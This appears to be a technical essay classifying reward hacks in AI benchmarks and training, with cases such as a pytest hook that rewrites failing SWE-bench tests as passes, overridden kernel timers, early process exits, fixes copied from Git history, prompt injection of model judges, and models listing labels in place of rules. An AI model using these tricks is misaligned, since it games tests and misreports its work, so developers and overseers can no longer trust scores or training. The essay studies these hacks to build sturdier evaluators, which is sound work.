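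A lucky pass affects training the same way an earned one does. If one attempt in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65. If the questions change every time, the update reinforces a string of letters that will almost certainly be wrong next time. But if the questions stay the same, the update reinforces the correct string, so the policy begins to learn the answer key from the reward alone.

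The bound also depends on how much information the evaluator returns. Suppose the ten questions never change and the evaluator returns the number of right answers. Someone who changes one answer at a time and checks the score each time can work out the whole key and submit it within 22 attempts. The evaluator would be working as designed. Dullien requires a security property to be a true statement about the intended machine, and "no better than guessing" is not true of this evaluator. The guesser has therefore not exploited the evaluator in his sense, although a designer who wanted that property has built the wrong one.

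For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the chance of success without knowledge. As a practical substitute, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* running an agent that gives empty responses and treating any score above zero as a flaw in the evaluation logic. Kang (2025) reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that an agent that did nothing outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with a user. That agent sent no crafted input, so an evaluator can lack the property even when nobody is attacking it.

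### A configuration file in SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues, who audited ten agent benchmarks, open with a case from SWE-bench. Each SWE-bench task is a bug report from a real software project, and the submission is a patch to the project's code. SWE-bench divides its evaluation into five steps, the last of which only compiles the results. The other four work as follows:

1. *Setup.* The harness starts a fresh container, an isolated environment that holds the project and the software it needs.
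2. *Patch application.* It copies the submitted patch into the container and applies it.
3. *Test execution.* A script in the container restores the test files that belong to the task to their proper versions and runs the tests. The harness saves everything they print in a log.
4. *Grading.* Outside the container, the harness searches the log for lines that report passed and failed tests. If all required tests passed, it marks the task as resolved.

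Many of the projects use the pytest test framework, which automatically loads configuration files from the test directories and the directories above them (pytest, *Writing plugins*). These files can contain hooks, which are functions that pytest calls while it collects tests, runs them and reports the results.

Wang and colleagues submitted a patch that adds a file containing a pytest hook. The evaluation script restores only the test files on its list, so the new file is still there when the tests start. pytest loads it, and the hook changes each test result to a pass. The file is nine lines long and passes almost every task in the benchmark without fixing any of the bugs. The researchers built this attack by hand to demonstrate the flaw in the evaluator, so it does not show how readily a model would find the same exploit during training.

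A trust boundary separates the components that a designer controls from those that somebody else can influence, and anything that crosses it needs checking. In SWE-bench, the container protects the rest of the computer from submitted code, but it doesn't protect the verdict. The verdict depends on a log written inside the container by a process that has loaded a file from the submission. Pytest accepts any configuration file in the right place, and the harness accepts the log without an independent check on the results, so the submission can write its own test results.

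A separate environment for grading doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the developers graded each patch outside the environment where the model had worked, so changes the model had made to that environment could not carry over directly. SWE-bench's fresh container gives the same protection, but the configuration file is part of the patch, so the harness itself carries it into the new container. The Beam developers also used a model to check passing submissions for reward hacking, and gave no reward to those it classified as successful hacks.

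The weird state appears when a required test fails and the hook changes its result. The container then holds an unfixed bug and a record that the test for this bug passed. This combination never occurs in the evaluator the designers presumably had in mind, because that evaluator always records what the test found. It isn't a transitory state either, because pytest next prints the false result.

The remaining components then work normally. pytest reports a pass for each test, the parser finds those lines in the log, and the harness compares them with the list of required tests and marks the task as resolved. The harness is in a sane state, because a correct patch could have produced the same log. A defence that detects weird states and stops the program, as Dullien recommends, therefore can't rely on this log alone.

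The SWE-bench harness now also records the exit status of the test command, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. If the status signals failure but the log shows no failed test, the harness rejects the run. According to a code comment, the check was added because configuration files can print their own "passed" lines. It works against a patch that only adds lines to the log. But the exit status comes from the same process that loaded the submitted file, so a hook that changes the results inside that process could make the log and the status agree.

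### Nobody wrote down the intended evaluator

Calling the altered test result a weird state assumes that we know what the designers intended, and SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* supports two readings of their intent. It says that the harness runs the tests to verify that the patch resolves the issue, and on this reading the state is weird. But it also defines a resolved task as one in which the patch made the required tests pass, which the configuration file arguably did. On this second, literal reading, the intended machine applies a patch and runs pytest, and running pytest includes loading the project's configuration files. An honest patch might also need to change one of those files.

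Dullien describes the intended machine of real software as "only implicitly specified", and says that programmers' specifications are often missing or highly incomplete. He could define his own server completely in a few lines, but the equivalent for SWE-bench would be an exact definition of what counts as fixing each bug. If developers had that definition in a form a computer could check, they would use it as the evaluator.

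Maintainers add to the specification when they notice a case it doesn't settle. SWE-bench treats a skipped test as a failure if the patch was supposed to make that test pass, but not if the test already passed before the patch. For some projects, the harness looks only for reported failures, so a test that is missing from the log counts as a success. Under that rule, a test suite that never started would pass everything, so the harness also checks for signs that the suite ran. Each of these rules is a decision about what the evaluator should do, and until someone made that decision, there was no clear answer to whether the corresponding state was weird.

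The answer can also depend on the instructions given to the policy. Under one prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a solution only has to pass the grader, and the problem description is only guidance. Under another, the policy must write ordinary solutions without reward hacks. A patch with the configuration file satisfies the first prompt and violates the second, even though the evaluator goes through exactly the same states in both cases.

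### Accepted errors without weird states

An evaluator can also reward a wrong answer while every part of it works as intended. The incorrect median program, for example, returned the right number in all ten tests, and the evaluator recorded this correctly. If the intended machine is "run these ten tests", it never had the property that only correct programs get the reward, so the program violated no security property in Dullien's sense, although it is still an accepted error.

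Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTBoost* that some SWE-bench patches also pass insufficient tests without resolving the issue. Preventing submissions from changing test results would not stop these patches, because they really do pass the tests. The essay *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, which shares its title with Kang's talk, gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent asked how long a route takes answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the evaluator accepted this although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

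The ten-question evaluator can also go wrong in this way, even though its script compares every letter with the key correctly. If the designer puts the right option third 40% of the time, a policy that always picks the third option passes with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. That is about 110 times the rate of a guesser.

Better engineering can close particular gaps of this kind, but the theorem of Skalse and colleagues suggests that some will remain even if the code implements the proxy faithfully. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem along with a corrected version of a more hopeful result. If the set of policies is finite and meets a technical condition, a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists. The more hopeful result is useful for choosing among a few finished policies, but less so for training, which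 adjusts parameters almost continuously instead of choosing from a short list.

### Hacks that take a single step

Many reward hacks lack the programming stage in Dullien's account, in which the attacker sends further input to a program already in a weird state. The blank answer sheet puts the script into a weird state, and the script's next step is to give the reward. The policy also sends the configuration file in a single submission and sends nothing afterwards.

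The program in the file is ordinary Python, and Python runs it as documented. Dullien suggests that attackers usually try to take control of the processor so that they can stop programming the awkward weird machine and program a computer whose rules they know. An evaluator that runs submitted code gives them such a computer from the start.

Formally, an exploit may need no further input, so single-step hacks can still meet the definition. But most of the theory concerns the stage where the attacker supplies further input, which these hacks leave out. With a blank submission, the attacker has no unfamiliar instruction set to learn and no program fragments to reuse in the next attack, so "the script accepts empty input" describes the problem just as well. More of the theory applies when an agent acts over many steps, because an early action can change the evaluator's state and later actions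 can build on the change. The agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* can come across a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script while they explore the workspace for ordinary reasons.

### Running code and reading text

Bratus and colleagues view an exploit as proof of an unexpected computation. That view doesn't help much with a coding evaluator, whose purpose is to run whatever program the policy submits, because the policy can trigger any computation by writing a program that performs it. Dullien's insistence on a security property is more useful because it focuses on what the computation can affect. A submitted sorting function may compute anything, as long as it can change the test results only by sorting correctly.

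A model judge is harder to fit into the scheme because it has no intended state machine. Its developers trained it rather than designing its internal states, so no abstraction map defines which of them are sane. The software that runs the model does have an intended design, which is to carry out the model's arithmetic, but it can do this without error while the model gives nonsense a high score. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, single symbols and gibberish earned rewards, and this required no computer malfunction.

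The code around a judge is easier to analyse. Wang and colleagues found that WebArena pastes the agent's answer into the prompt of its model judge, with nothing to separate it from the instructions. An answer worded as guidance for the judge can change the verdict. This resembles the certificate problem more than a weird machine, because the harness encodes the text as an answer but the judge can decode it as an instruction. Clear markers around the answer should help, but they can't give the guarantee that a parser gives, because no grammar determines how a language model interprets its prompt.

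### Three kinds of reward hack

These difficulties suggest the following criterion. If the evaluator the designer had in mind would also have given the reward, the hack is due to a *gap in the specification*. If it would not have, but every component did something that its own design provides for, the hack is a *misuse of an intended feature*. If it would not have, and some component entered a state that its own design doesn't provide for and continued from there to the reward, the hack is a *weird-machine exploit*.

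The ten-question evaluator can have all three problems. As an example of the middle row, suppose the examiner can cancel a faulty question by leaving a note in the folder with the answer sheets, and submissions can write to the same folder.

| Kind | Ten-question example | What went wrong | Where to start a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the specification | Always choosing the third option | The designer's own evaluator accepts the sheet too often | The questions and the key |
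| Misuse of an intended feature | Leaving a note that cancels all ten questions | The feature works, but the submission can use it | Write access to the folder |
| Weird-machine exploit | Handing in a blank sheet | The script finishes without having read an answer | A check that accepts only sheets with ten answers |

By this criterion, the SWE-bench configuration file misuses an intended feature, at least if the intended evaluator is one that verifies fixes. pytest loads such files by design and documents hooks that control reporting. Dullien's definition, applied to SWE-bench's evaluator as a whole, would still count the file as an exploit, since the evaluator reaches a state that has no counterpart in the intended machine and violates its security property. The criterion is narrower because it is applied to each component separately. This makes it more useful for repairs, because pytest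 is working as documented and looking for a malfunction in it would waste time. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone", and the repair here has to take the feature away from the submission.

Researchers often use one word for all three kinds. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults, applies "exploit" both to an agent that ran code on the grader and to agents that substituted a temporary recovery for a durable fix. If the checks pass a temporary recovery because they were not written to test durability, that is a gap in the specification. Running code on the grader is at least a misuse of a feature, and may be a weird-machine exploit, depending on how the agent did it.

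Other classifications divide reward hacks by what the policy exploited or damaged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, notes that existing taxonomies cover exploiting test suites, degrading solution quality, and manipulating the execution environment. The last category contains both misuses and weird-machine exploits, because an agent that manipulates its environment may be using a documented feature or may have corrupted a component. The survey also recommends that researchers who report reward hacks state the rule they used to identify an exploit. Under the criterion here, they would also have to state which intended evaluator they assumed, since a literal reading of SWE-bench's guide would turn the configuration file into a gap in the specification.

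Model judges need a convention for what counts as intended behaviour, because a trained model has no design that specifies which of its states are intended. The simplest convention is to treat the judge's trained behaviour as part of the specification, since the developer adopted it as the grading standard. Gibberish that earns a high score then exploits a gap in the specification. An answer that gives the judge instructions misuses an intended feature, because the prompt is meant to carry the developer's instructions and the harness also inserts the submission there.

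## Which recorded reward hacks fit the description

To sort a reward hack by this criterion, you need to know what each part of the evaluator did, and a short incident report often leaves that out. The audit of ten agent benchmarks by Wang and colleagues records it in detail. They used BenchJack, a system that drives a coding agent through a benchmark's code in three stages:

1. *Reconnaissance.* The agent maps how the benchmark scores an attempt and where anything the tested model controls reaches the evaluator.
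2. *Flaw scan.* It searches for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers derived from earlier incidents, and lists the tasks that each flaw affects.
3. *Exploit construction.* It writes an exploit, runs it, and keeps improving it until the score stops rising.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, can't alter the benchmark beforehand, and may use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation.

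BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, where the exploit passed 300 of 903. The ten exploits are better evidence than the 219 flaws, because the scan lists a flaw before anyone has tried to exploit it.

### Eight classes of flaw

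| Class in the audit | Example | Kind of reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share one container | None by itself |
| Answers shipped with the test | A public repository contains NetArena's answers | Gap in the specification, with reservations |
| Code execution in the evaluator | AgentBench's grader runs part of an answer as a program | Weird-machine exploit |
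| Prompt injection of a model judge | A WebArena answer poses as guidance for the judge | Misuse of an intended feature |
| Weak string matching | A WebArena answer lists every number from 0 to 999 | Gap in the specification |
| Evaluation logic gaps | MLE-bench doesn't treat a crash during scoring as a failure | Gap or weird-machine exploit |
| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file the agent can write | Misuse of an intended feature |
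| Excessive permissions | An AgentBench process can control the host's containers | None by itself |

Four of the classes are hard to assign. Isolation failures and excessive permissions describe what an agent can reach, so the kind of hack depends on what the agent does with that access. Wang and colleagues note that excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own.

Evaluation logic gaps are of two kinds. MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, catches any error raised during scoring and records a missing score, which later code doesn't treat as a failure. This resembles the blank answer sheet, because the evaluator finishes without grading anything. The second kind is a shortcut in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, some of which are impossible. An agent passes an impossible task by ending with the action "fail", whether or not it has looked at the task. Here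 the evaluator scores the action correctly, but the action is weak evidence that the agent understood the task.

Hacks that copy an answer shipped with the task are hard to classify for a different reason. The copied answer is correct, so an evaluator that checks only answers should accept it. The hack is then a gap in the specification, but only if the designer's evaluator was not meant to check where the answer came from.

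The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues classify the SWE-bench configuration file as an isolation failure in one place and as trusting untrusted output in another. This is harmless in a checklist for benchmark designers, but it means a count of flaws by class can't be converted into shares of the three kinds. The ten exploits are easier to count than the flaws.

### Ten exploits and their repairs

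| Benchmark | What the exploit did | Kind | Tasks hacked | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Changed test results through a configuration file | Misuse | 100% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software bugs) | Mostly replaced the program that reads the test log | Misuse | 100% | 23% |
| FrontierSWE (very long coding tasks) | Wrote the reward file in advance and replaced the program that computes it | Misuse | 100% | 100% |
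| SkillsBench (tests of agent skills) | Replaced the test runners | Misuse | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Made the grader install a fake test runner | Misuse | 100% | 95% |
| OSWorld | Faked the desktop state and ran code on the grading computer | Mixed | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | Read the answers from task files | Mostly gap | 100% | 6% |
| MLE-bench | Reconstructed the hidden answers from public data | Gap | 99% | 99% |
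| AgentBench | Replaced the comparison function in the running grader | Weird machine | 33% | 15% |
| NetArena (network administration) | Replaced the answer check in the running grader | Weird machine | 99% | 69% |

The AgentBench exploit is the clearest weird machine in the audit. The grader for its database tasks ran a submitted answer as code if the answer looked like a list. With one such answer, BenchJack replaced the grader's comparison function with one that always reports a match. The grader then passed every later database answer, whatever it contained. NetArena's grader is supposed to run submitted code, because the answers in its largest part are programs, but nothing in its design lets a submission rewrite the answer check.

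In both cases, later inputs benefit from the first, as in Dullien's attack on the linked list, but they don't have to program anything because the altered grader accepts any answer. If a developer used such a grader for training, the exploit would partly limit its own reinforcement, because once every attempt in a group passes, every advantage is zero and the update favours none of them. The exploit would be reinforced most in the group where it first appeared, because its score would be compared with those of attempts that the grader had already failed.

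The most debatable entries in the table are SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench, where BenchJack replaced a real program with a fake one. I chose to count these exploits as misuses because BenchJack used ordinary write access to make the replacement, the operating system ran the program it found, and the real program never ran, so it never entered a weird state. However, Dullien allows for weird states that come from damage to a stored program. Under that reading, these four would join AgentBench and NetArena as weird machines, bringing the total to six of the ten exploits instead of two.

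BenchJack's result on WebArena tasks graded by a model judge also depends on its stand-in for the tested model answering the calls meant for the judge. A policy in training normally couldn't answer those calls.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld, WebArena and AgentBench. Repeating the attack and repair for up to three rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Wang and colleagues describe this as a fall from near 100%, although AgentBench started at about a third.

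The two weird-machine exploits show why some repairs lasted and others didn't. AgentBench's new grader reads an answer as data and never runs it, which closed that route completely. The remaining 15% came from other tasks. NetArena's new grader still ran submitted programs inside its own process. It gave them fewer functions and restored its checking functions afterwards. BenchJack instead altered a function in a shared mathematics library, and every later comparison used the altered version. Dullien's objection to blocking single techniques applies to NetArena's repair, since the submission could still change the state in which the grader ran.

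BenchJack also got around a repair meant to stop a misuse. The repaired SWE-bench Verified rejects patches that contain certain configuration files, so BenchJack put its code in an ordinary project file that Python loads when the tests start. Across the ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader read data produced in a process, container or user account separate from the agent's.

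### A clock that the submission can replace

KernelBench asks a model to write fast GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors. Its evaluator checks a kernel's output and then times it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a submission could replace the evaluator's clock function with one that always returns zero. The evaluator then calculated an infinite speedup for an unoptimised kernel.

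The evaluator relied on a clock that the submission could change, because both ran in the same process. Breaking the clock put the timing code in a state it wasn't designed to handle, and the code kept running and produced a reward. This is a weird-machine exploit that needs no further input. Zhong and colleagues take it from an earlier public report as an example of what their automated attackers and repairers should handle.

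Other hacks of the same benchmark leave the evaluator intact. GPUs can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) appeared faster than they were by running work on other streams, for an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. The streams and the timer both worked as documented, but a designer who wanted to measure total running time would not have rewarded the false speedup, so this is a misuse of an intended feature. The developers fixed it by making the timer wait for all streams.

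In another hack of this kind, the kernel returned an object that looked like a finished result but computed its contents only when the correctness check read them, after the timer had stopped. The evaluator trusted the object's type, so its timing left out the computation it was supposed to measure.

A third KernelBench task had a gap in its specification. It asked for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but all of its test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned inputs of the tested size unchanged and computed the function correctly for other sizes. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) records a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark, and treats the working fallback as a sign of deliberate hacking. The classification doesn't depend on whether the hack was deliberate, because the output was correct for every input the evaluator supplied and the timing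 was accurate.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, warns that new, often harder-to-detect exploits appear after the benchmark's developers patch known ones. It advises people to inspect any kernel with a very high score.

### Ending the process before the tests

Some coding evaluators run the submission and the tests in one process and read its exit status, where zero means success. A submission can therefore pass by ending the process with status zero before any test checks an answer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* includes this hack in a set of questions used to test whether a model recognises reward hacks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier reports of similar hacks, including Anthropic's November 2025 paper on reward hacking in production training.

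The evaluator treats the exit status as a summary of the test results, even though no tests ran. It reaches the state "finished successfully, nothing tested", so by the criterion this is a weird-machine exploit, like the blank answer sheet. The term overstates what the submission does, however, because it prevents an intended computation without triggering an unintended one, and the process can't receive further input once it has ended.

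Ending the process is not enough on its own when the harness requires a reported pass for each test. BenchJack's second exploit for SWE-bench Verified therefore wrote false passes to the log before ending the process.

### Fixes copied from repository history

Developers often build a coding task by copying a project's repository and resetting it to a point before a bug was fixed. The reset only moves a pointer in Git, the system that stores the project's history, so the real fix can remain in storage until a separate clean-up removes it. An agent can look up the fix and submit it.

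NIST reported in November 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents doing this. According to Wang and colleagues, the model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that retrieved fixes from history, or copied the missing code from leftover build files, in training runs as well as evaluation runs. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on a training system for coding agents, gives rates of 4.6% to 20.5% for reading the history before the developers blocked it, and another 1.9% for downloading the reference fix.

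Whoever prepared these tasks assumed the reset would remove the answer. The evaluator received a working patch and accepted it, so it never left its intended states. The agent needed several steps to find the fix, but no later input built on a change to the evaluator.

Copying is an accepted error only if the task is to work out the patch, which is presumably what a developer wants to train, rather than just to produce one that works. I would call it a gap in the specification, since an evaluator that sees only the patch can't tell whether the policy copied it or worked it out. A security engineer would call it a leaked secret. The policy passes the ten-question test because it has found the answer key, and checking its answers won't reveal that.

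In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for an existing fix even when none is available. The 20 tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui removed all later history, blocked the network and gave the agents read-only access. Nearly every model still looked for one, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some read Git's internal storage directly, and some searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the project. Gui didn't count ordinary browsing of the full history as cheating.

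Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The records from *Maco-RL* and *LEGO-RL* make that plausible, but Gui observed finished models and didn't compare training runs with and without leaks.

### Labels in place of a rule

Helff and colleagues gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule that explains the labels. A correct rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The verifier applied the submitted rule to the same trains and checked whether it produced the right labels.

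Some models instead listed the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). Others disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Both approaches get every label right but would be useless for a new train.

The verifier treated agreement with the examples as evidence of a general rule, which is a plain gap in the specification. It ran each submission exactly as designed, carried no altered state over to later inputs, and reported accurately on the labels.

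Renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again exposed the lists, because a rule about red cars still works after renaming and a list of names doesn't. The GPT-4 family and the other tested models without this kind of reinforcement learning produced no such shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones.

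Those comparisons don't show whether training caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of one model and changed only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap between the two kinds of score opened partway through training and kept growing, but it stayed near zero when the renaming check was the reward. They tested only this one type of puzzle, so the frequency could be very different elsewhere.

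### Code-like text that nobody runs

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with the one a human annotator specified. It checks for exact matches on fixed details, such as an email's identifier, and uses a language model to judge free text.

This verifier also served as a training reward. In the search tasks, the only such action is the final message to the user, so the reward depended heavily on how the judge read that message. The policy learned to fill it with strings resembling increasingly complex code. In the published example, the user wants to know which contact appears in the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message that begins like an answer, turns into a long, convoluted series of conditional commands, and never names anyone.

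The judge only read the code and nothing executed it, though the hack looks like a classic exploit. The surrounding software passed on the judge's verdict as designed. If a judge's trained behaviour counts as part of the specification, the hack exploits a gap in it, as the gibberish did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The strings grew more complex during training, but each was a complete attempt. The policy's parameters carried over from one attempt to the next, but no change in the judge's state did.

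Froger and colleagues stopped the hack by adding a second check, the same for every task, on the style of the message. They report that their verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories from various models, but that sample may not have included any such messages.

### How much of the record each kind covers

Of the five hacks discussed most above, excluding those in the BenchJack audit, the replaced clock and the early exit are weird-machine exploits, though only the replaced clock involves much unintended computation. The copied fixes, the lists of labels and the code-like messages exploit gaps. But a handful of well-known cases is a poor basis for a percentage, since people report the hacks that surprise them.

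*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) provides a better count from a single setting. Agents wrote GPU kernels, and a combination of automatic checks and a language model flagged 589 of the submissions, or 14.5%. Sorted by the criterion, they divide as follows:

| Hack | Submissions | Share of flagged submissions | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 44% | Gap |
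| Overriding the timing functions | 134 | 23% | Weird machine |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 | 17% | Misuse |
| Saving results during the correctness check and replaying them during timing | 67 | 11% | Misuse |
| Rarer hacks | 29 | 5% | Unsorted |

A little under a quarter of the flagged submissions corrupted a component of the evaluator. The largest group only exploited a tolerant measure, and some people wouldn't call all of those submissions hacking. Zhong and colleagues set their threshold for a successful attack high enough to exclude a few low-precision kernels they considered arguably legitimate. Without the low-precision group, the share of weird-machine exploits would rise to 41%. The figures exclude any hacks the checks missed.

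Records from training contain fewer weird machines. The stream trick in *CUDA-L1*, the copied code in *Maco-RL*, the Gaia2 messages and the lists of labels all worked without corrupting the evaluator. Apart from reading the history, the most frequent hack in *LEGO-RL* was editing the test files, a misuse of write access with an incidence of 2.4% to 19.4%. The early exit is an exception if it counts as a weird machine.

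One likely reason is that auditors see more than a policy in training, which may see only the task and its surroundings. BenchJack reads the evaluator's source code and looks for a flaw that would let it pass as many tasks as possible. In one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues' attackers found that they could search the evaluator's memory for the reference program and slow it down, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers who could read the evaluator's code succeeded with this twice, but none found it in 49 attempts without that access.

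## How a learner finds an exploit

A policy in training has to produce an exploit to find it, because the only information each update takes from the evaluator is its scores. An auditor with the evaluator's source code could find the exploit by reading the code.

### The gradient stops at the score

Let π be the policy, θ its parameters, and *r*(*y*) the reward for an output *y*. The average reward is *J*(θ) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*), summed over all possible outputs. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities π(*y*) but not the rewards, so the gradient of the average reward is Σ *r*(*y*) ∇π(*y*). Since ∇π(*y*) equals π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), this sum is an average over the policy's own outputs:

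∇*J*(θ) = E[*r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)]

This is the policy-gradient formula. A training program estimates the average by sampling outputs from the policy, getting a score for each, and multiplying each score by the direction in which the parameters would move to make that output more likely. Many algorithms use the advantage instead of the raw reward, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The formula takes derivatives only of the policy, and the evaluator contributes one number per output. The update has the same form whether the evaluator is a test script or a neural network. It contains no information about which check an answer failed or how close a rejected answer came to passing. Security engineers call this query access, because the attacker can submit inputs and see verdicts but can't look inside. By contrast, an attacker who has an image classifier's parameters can differentiate the classifier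 itself and compute which change to the image would alter the verdict.

A learner can find an exploit with only query access to the evaluator. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports experiments on realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls. Plain search, a simple form of reinforcement learning and a limited budget of queries were each enough to exploit the bugs for high reward with few correct answers.

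A simplified policy shows what the formula implies for a single exploit. Give every possible output its own adjustable weight, and let the standard softmax function turn the weights into probabilities. Suppose the policy produces the exploit with probability *p*, and the evaluator accepts a share *f* of these exploits and a share *q* of all the policy's outputs. The gradient for the exploit's weight is then

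*p* × (*f* − *q*)

Training makes an exploit more likely only if the evaluator accepts it more often than it accepts the average output, and the increase is proportional to how often the policy already produces the exploit. This describes the update averaged over all possible outputs. An actual update uses a finite sample, and if the exploit isn't in that sample, its reward doesn't affect the update.

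Real policies share their parameters among all their outputs, so reinforcing one output can make another more likely, even one the policy has never produced. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect reports that when it secretly rewarded a small language model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Side effects like this don't depend on how the evaluator would score the second output, so they make an exploit more likely only if it happens to resemble something that training already rewards.

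### Propensity times acceptance

Propensity is the share of the policy's outputs that show a certain pattern. Exposure is the share of outputs that show the pattern and are wrongly rewarded. It equals propensity multiplied by the evaluator's false-positive rate for that pattern.

Suppose a policy produces 256 responses per training step, and a model judge wrongly accepts some responses that follow either of two patterns. The policy produces the first pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, so it earns about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. The policy produces the second pattern only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 1.2 rewards per step. The first pattern is rewarded more than twice as often, but an auditor who tested only the judge would rank the second as the worse weakness because the judge accepts it at a higher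 rate.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy finds first. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that solved mathematics problems and received its reward from a model judge. They took 14 patterns of worthless answer that earlier researchers had used to fool judges, such as a lone bracket, random characters, an unsupported claim to be correct, or the words "Thought process:" followed by nothing. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems.

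Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses matched any of these patterns, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded an average of fewer than 0.03 per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They trained three versions and rotated the rates among the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This kept the policy's tendency to produce a pattern independent of whether the judges accepted it.

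The researchers recorded each pattern's exposure before training, then did 36 main runs of 300 steps, including three controls without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that showed it, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 of these runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

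The false-positive rate does better on the broader question of which patterns a policy exploits at all. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone and 84.7% for propensity alone. Many patterns almost never fool a given judge, and the false-positive rate is enough to rule those out. Propensity helps predict which of the remaining patterns the policy will exploit.

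Exposure also predicted the timing. The step at which exploitation began fell roughly as one over exposure:

log *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 log *x*

where *t* is the step and *x* is the number of rewarded exploits per step at the start. In the worked example, this puts the first pattern's onset at about step 87 and the second's at about step 243. A simple explanation is that a pattern needs a certain number of rewards before it takes off, so doubling the rate halves the wait. Before their onsets, the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards each.

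Six further runs each had only two planted patterns, one with higher exposure and the other with either higher propensity or a higher false-positive rate. In all six, the policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure before the other, always in the first half of the predicted range of steps. Two of these runs had nearly the same numbers as the worked example, and in them the policy exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate first, at steps 60 and 50.

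In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule and predicted which pattern the policy would exploit instead. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three runs, while those based on the false-positive rate were correct in none. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's outputs overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage over an ordinary answer.

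Exposure helps explain why a policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate model it came from. When Lyu and colleagues tested both, the fine-tuned judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%. With the same three policies and hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

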